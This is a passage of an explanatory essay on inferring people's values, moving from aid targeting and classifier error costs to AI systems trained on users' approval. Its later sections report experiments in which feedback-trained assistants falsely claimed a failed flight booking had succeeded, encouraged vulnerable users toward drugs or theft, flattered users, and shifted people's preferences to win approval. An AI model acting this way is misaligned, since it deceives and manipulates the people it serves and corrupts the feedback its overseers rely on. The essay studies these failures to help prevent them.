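The 2003 score, unlike the 1999 score, is close to residents' views on indigenous households. One sentence in the paper swaps residents and the 1999 policy, but the paper's figures agree with the team's later account, VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). The residents' figure for income is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Residents also gave more weight to children's health than the 1999 policy did, and more than they expected parents to give it.

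Ranking households by the residents' values would have given indigenous families far higher priority, but it would have raised average consumption by only about 1.4% and reduced sick days per child from 0.645 to 0.634 a month. A designer who looked only at these averages could easily miss a disagreement about who should be paid.

To infer the implied weights, Björkegren and colleagues assume that details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the policy gives that household. Without an assumption of this kind, they could not use the ranking to separate the weights on households from the weights on outcomes. The implied weights also may not match what officials intended, since officials may not have known who would gain most.

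The survey respondents were not the families the score had ranked, and they judged hypothetical households a quarter of a century later. The grants also affected people who never received one, because recipients shared money with neighbours through gifts and loans. The data show the average size of this effect, but not whether paying some families helps neighbours more than paying others.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has consulted people more like those its grants are meant to help. IDinsight, a research organisation, surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell in 2018–19, and ran another survey in 2025. GiveWell uses the results as one input in deciding how much weight to give different benefits. VoxDev's article proposes that governments audit the values in each policy before adopting it, and that local groups do the same without waiting for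 permission.

### Finding the cost of two kinds of error

Metric elicitation uses a series of simple choices to infer how much weight people give to different kinds of error. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) set out the method for classifiers, programs that sort cases into groups such as poor and not poor. Researchers show someone the errors that two classifiers make and ask which classifier she prefers. From her answers, they work out the measure she would want used to judge any classifier.

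An aid system that predicts poverty from phone records, for example, will wrongly refuse some poor households and wrongly pay some richer ones. Suppose a villager thinks one wrongful refusal is as bad as k wrongful payments. Her measure of a system's cost is then

cost = k × wrongful refusals + wrongful payments

The researchers start by assuming that k is between 0 and 16. System A makes 30 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments. System B makes only 20 wrongful refusals, and the researchers vary its wrongful payments. In the first question, B makes 180, so it avoids ten refusals at the price of 80 extra payments, or eight for each. If she prefers B, her k must be above 8. The next question tries the middle of the remaining range:

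| Question | B's wrongful payments | Extra payments per refusal avoided | Her choice | Range left for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 8 | B | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 220 | 12 | A | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 200 | 10 | B | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 210 | 11 | A | 10 to 11 |

Each answer halves the range, so four questions are enough to find k to within one. If she had chosen A by mistake in the first question, the researchers would have looked only below 8. She would then have chosen B every time, and they would have wrongly put k between 7 and 8. A run of identical answers that ends at the edge of the range is a reason to repeat the first question.

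*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a thesis on the method, uses only combinations of errors that some classifier could produce. Its procedures allow for some inconsistency in people's answers and can recover measures that are ratios, such as the share of payments that goes to poor households.

The thesis gives the example of questioning a doctor. Doctors see the results of both missed diagnoses and false alarms, but patients suffer them and may weigh them differently. People could also disagree about errors in aid. A villager who was wrongly refused might have a k of 10.5, while an official who has to defend the budget might have a k of 2. In the first question, the villager's costs are 415 for system A and 390 for system B, so she prefers B. The official's costs are 160 for A and 220 for B, so he prefers A. The questions reveal each person's k, but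 not whose k should guide the system.

The formula also counts every wrongful refusal as equally bad, whether the family is just below the poverty line or starving. To test this, researchers could show the villager two systems that make the same number of each kind of error, but where one wrongly refuses poorer families. If she prefers one system, no value of k can represent her judgment, and the measure needs to account for how poor the refused families are.

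## What happens when AI is trained on people's approval

Developers keep adjusting an assistant trained on approval until people approve more often, whereas the aid programs a villager compares won't change in response to her answer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes growing interest in also training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect.

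An assistant can earn more approval by giving better help or by changing what people notice, believe or want. Evaluators can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

### How a good measure goes bad

Suppose 100 people a week ask an assistant whether to put their savings into opening a shop. Vague answers win approval from 40% of those who get them and make no difference to their life satisfaction a year later. Frank answers win approval from 70% and raise later satisfaction by 0.2 points on average. Flattering answers win approval from 90% and lower it by 0.1. Training on approval changes the mix:

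| | Vague answers | Frank answers | Flattering answers | People who approve | Total change in satisfaction a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 57 | +7 |
| Partway through | 10 | 80 | 10 | 69 | +15 |
| After training | 0 | 10 | 90 | 88 | −7 |

Approval passes a reasonable check before training, because the 57 people who approve go on to gain 0.08 points on average, while the other 43 gain 0.05. The first part of training also helps people, because frank answers replace vague ones. After that, approval can rise much further only if flattering answers replace frank ones. People still judge each kind of answer as they did before training, when the check passed only because flattering answers were rare.

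Williams and colleagues produced this effect with simulated users. In one experiment, a user asked an assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another experiment, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Even when only 2% of users rated encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who interviewed 50 random users would expect to meet only one of the users at risk of being encouraged. But language models played all the users, and the researchers had decided how they would rate the chatbot's replies. The experiments therefore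 show what training can do if some people rate this way, but not how many people do.

### People prefer advice that flatters them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied real people's reactions to flattering advice. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Then they ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI's answer that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. These are the average differences between the people who got the flattering AI and those who got the critical one:

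| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Training a system on these quality ratings would make it more flattering and make its users less willing to make up with people they had quarrelled with. Those other people are also affected, but they were not asked to rate the AI.

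The results for real quarrels are hard to interpret. The researchers had instructed the critical AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also did not establish who was at fault, and a person who has been wronged may have nothing to apologise for. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more.

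Ibrahim and colleagues also ran something close to Mill's test. They had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels, and then choose one to continue with. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity. Direct comparison therefore did not remove the preference for flattery, though participants had used each AI for only a few minutes and had not yet lived with the advice.

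### Advice that people follow

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. But they were no better off on a combined measure of mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being. They had felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, but this difference had gone by the follow-up.

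The researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Among people with personal problems, those who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was equally large for people who had followed tips about their hobbies, so a developer who surveyed only the first group might have mistaken it for proof that the advice worked. Developers who ask people later whether advice helped also need a similar group to compare them with.

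The advice in the trial may still have been useful. One conversation may be too little to change a broad measure of well-being, and the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Someone who finally saw a doctor may have benefited in ways that questions about mood would not measure. People also do not follow AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

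### Handing over one's judgment

Anthropic studied real conversations with its AI assistant, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe risks of false belief, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

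The researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated, to see what users thought at the time. Conversations that put users' independence at risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whichever of the three risks was involved. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly come to believe something false.

Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's words, or adopted its moral judgments, in ways that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These users had seen the result, but most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so asking them again would probably have produced the same approval.

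These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could also reflect a considered wish to let someone else decide.

Training on human preferences need not make the problem worse. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the answers it rated highest. Claude took over the user's judgment about as often in those answers as in the others. Training Claude with this preference model would probably not have taught it to take over users' judgment, but it would not have corrected that behaviour.

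### Asking again once the outcome is known

One remedy is to collect approval after the consequences are clear. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. Put simply:

approval now = Σ b(s) × U(s)

approval in hindsight = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible outcome, U(s) is its value to the person, b(s) is the probability the person gives it after talking to the assistant, and p(s) is its probability according to a model of the world that ignores what the assistant said. Suppose a woman wants a television with a very sharp "8K" picture, and the one on offer has a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to her if the television is 8K and −1 if it isn't. If the assistant convinces her that the chance is 90%, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 −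 0.1 = 0.8. In hindsight, with the 20% chance, its expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. By exaggerating, the assistant can raise the first sum but not the second.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. During training, a language model played a shopper who talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and learned whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback. The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who shopped for imaginary products with hidden features:

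| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants differ widely in the bottom half of the table, but a developer who looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between them. This is the best evidence that any of these remedies works, though it comes from an easy case. Nobody had to live with the television, and one fact was enough to show whether the choice had been good. The researchers also told people what to look for, so the assistant had no chance to change what they wanted. The consequences of leaving a job or a marriage take years to appear, and simulating them would involve much more guesswork.

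### Following people for weeks

For decisions like these, Anderson and colleagues propose following up with consenting users days or weeks later. Developers would at first use these users' answers only to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after showing the answers were valid. In their example, a user keeps asking what a love interest's ambiguous messages mean, and each time the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is bad, but after some weeks the user may wish she had seen the truth sooner.

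Training on such outcomes is difficult because developers have to trace one late regret back to dozens of earlier answers. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to do it, each needing more resources than the last. Developers could score each answer for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out. Or they could compare whole conversations by how much people later regretted them. The first method works only if those qualities lead to better lives, which someone would still have to check by following up with people.

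Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use the term "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on immediate preferences. As a warning, they point to the companies behind recommendation algorithms, many of which moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value" but then defined it mostly as whether users kept coming back. Even a few weeks may be too short to judge an AI's effects. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

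Neither paper reports a trial of its proposals. A trial would have to account for who replies to the follow-up survey. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users regret following the assistant's advice. If 10% of them reply, along with 40% of the other 700, only 30 of the 310 people who reply will report regret, so the developer will see a regret rate of about 10% when the true rate is 30%. Paying a small random sample enough that nearly all of them reply would give a better estimate than a large voluntary survey.

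### Keeping some judgments out of training

Training on follow-up answers can fail in the same way as training on immediate approval. An assistant could earn favorable answers by persuading people that a bad decision had turned out well. Developers can guard against this by keeping some judgments out of training and using them only as a check.

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, mixing standard safety examples into the training left assistants manipulating users almost as much as before, but improved their results on safety tests. The tests had become less informative because the training included similar material. Using another AI to filter out the worst conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left subtler forms of manipulation.

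Judgments can influence a system even if no one trains on them directly. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of an assistant and measures users' later satisfaction with each, with a standard error of 0.1 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will look about 0.19 points better than it is, purely by luck. If some versions are better at talking people into feeling satisfied, the developer will tend to pick one of those. It is safer to choose a version by other means and then check it once, on new people. The check should also include people the assistant never spoke to, such as the other person in a user's quarrel.

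### When the system has changed the judge

Even judgments kept out of training may come from people whose standards the assistant has changed. Ibrahim and colleagues found a possible case in a trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those who used a flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory before the trial began. The people with the flattering AI spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them. The most likely explanation is that they had begun to compare their friends with a chatbot that always seemed to understand. If that explanation is right, people would rate the same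 friendships higher by the standards they held before the trial than by the ones they held after it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which standards an AI system should then follow. In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and values each showing at −100. But the first one turns him into a believer, who values each at +100. If we count leaving him alone as 0, three showings are worth:

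| Whose judgment counts | Value of three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob before he saw any | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

Most people would side with the earlier Bob, but if the AI were teaching him to enjoy books he had always dismissed, many would side with the later one, even though the numbers could be identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the judgments alone may not settle which of them should count.

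The argument for using a person's earlier judgment is that the system did not influence it. Carroll and colleagues show that a system following this rule can still have an incentive to influence people. Suppose Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI first interacted with him, and would lose interest in them if it left him alone. Under this rule, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories so that he kept believing them. The rule would also count against the government programme in Andhra Pradesh that taught women their water was unsafe, if they had been content before.

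Counting people's judgments at each moment gives no stage of life special weight. Recommendation algorithms that add up engagement do roughly this kind of counting. As Bob's case shows, this approach can reward a system for making someone briefly unhappy so that he is easy to please afterwards.

The later judgment has the advantage of experience, which is why Mill would have trusted it. But a system that maximises later approval has an incentive to make people satisfied with whatever they get. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

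Requiring both judgments to agree would protect Alice and Bob, but it would also rule out a great deal of help. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike the life if he took it up. His assistant could motivate him to write. Because he wants this now and would regret it later, the assistant must do nothing under this rule. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for handling changing preferences and found that every one either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be practical.

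Another answer is to let people decide in advance how an AI may influence them. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them and one that challenges them. Users could overrule the assistant at any time, which favours what they want now over what they wanted earlier. In another version of her story, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then one day asks it to order a burger. If she can always overrule the assistant, her earlier instruction was pointless, but if she can't, it is enforcing a wish she no longer holds.

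A designer who only wants to know whether a metric is sound can avoid part of this dispute by finding out what caused the change. Suppose users of an assistant come to prefer a risky investment that they used to reject. The designer could give the same facts to similar people through a source that gains nothing from their approval. If those people also come to prefer the investment, the facts probably caused the change, and the later judgment deserves more weight. If only the assistant's users change, the assistant has probably persuaded them in some other way, and their earlier judgment is the safer guide. The test would not help the poet, because he changes his mind by living as a poet.
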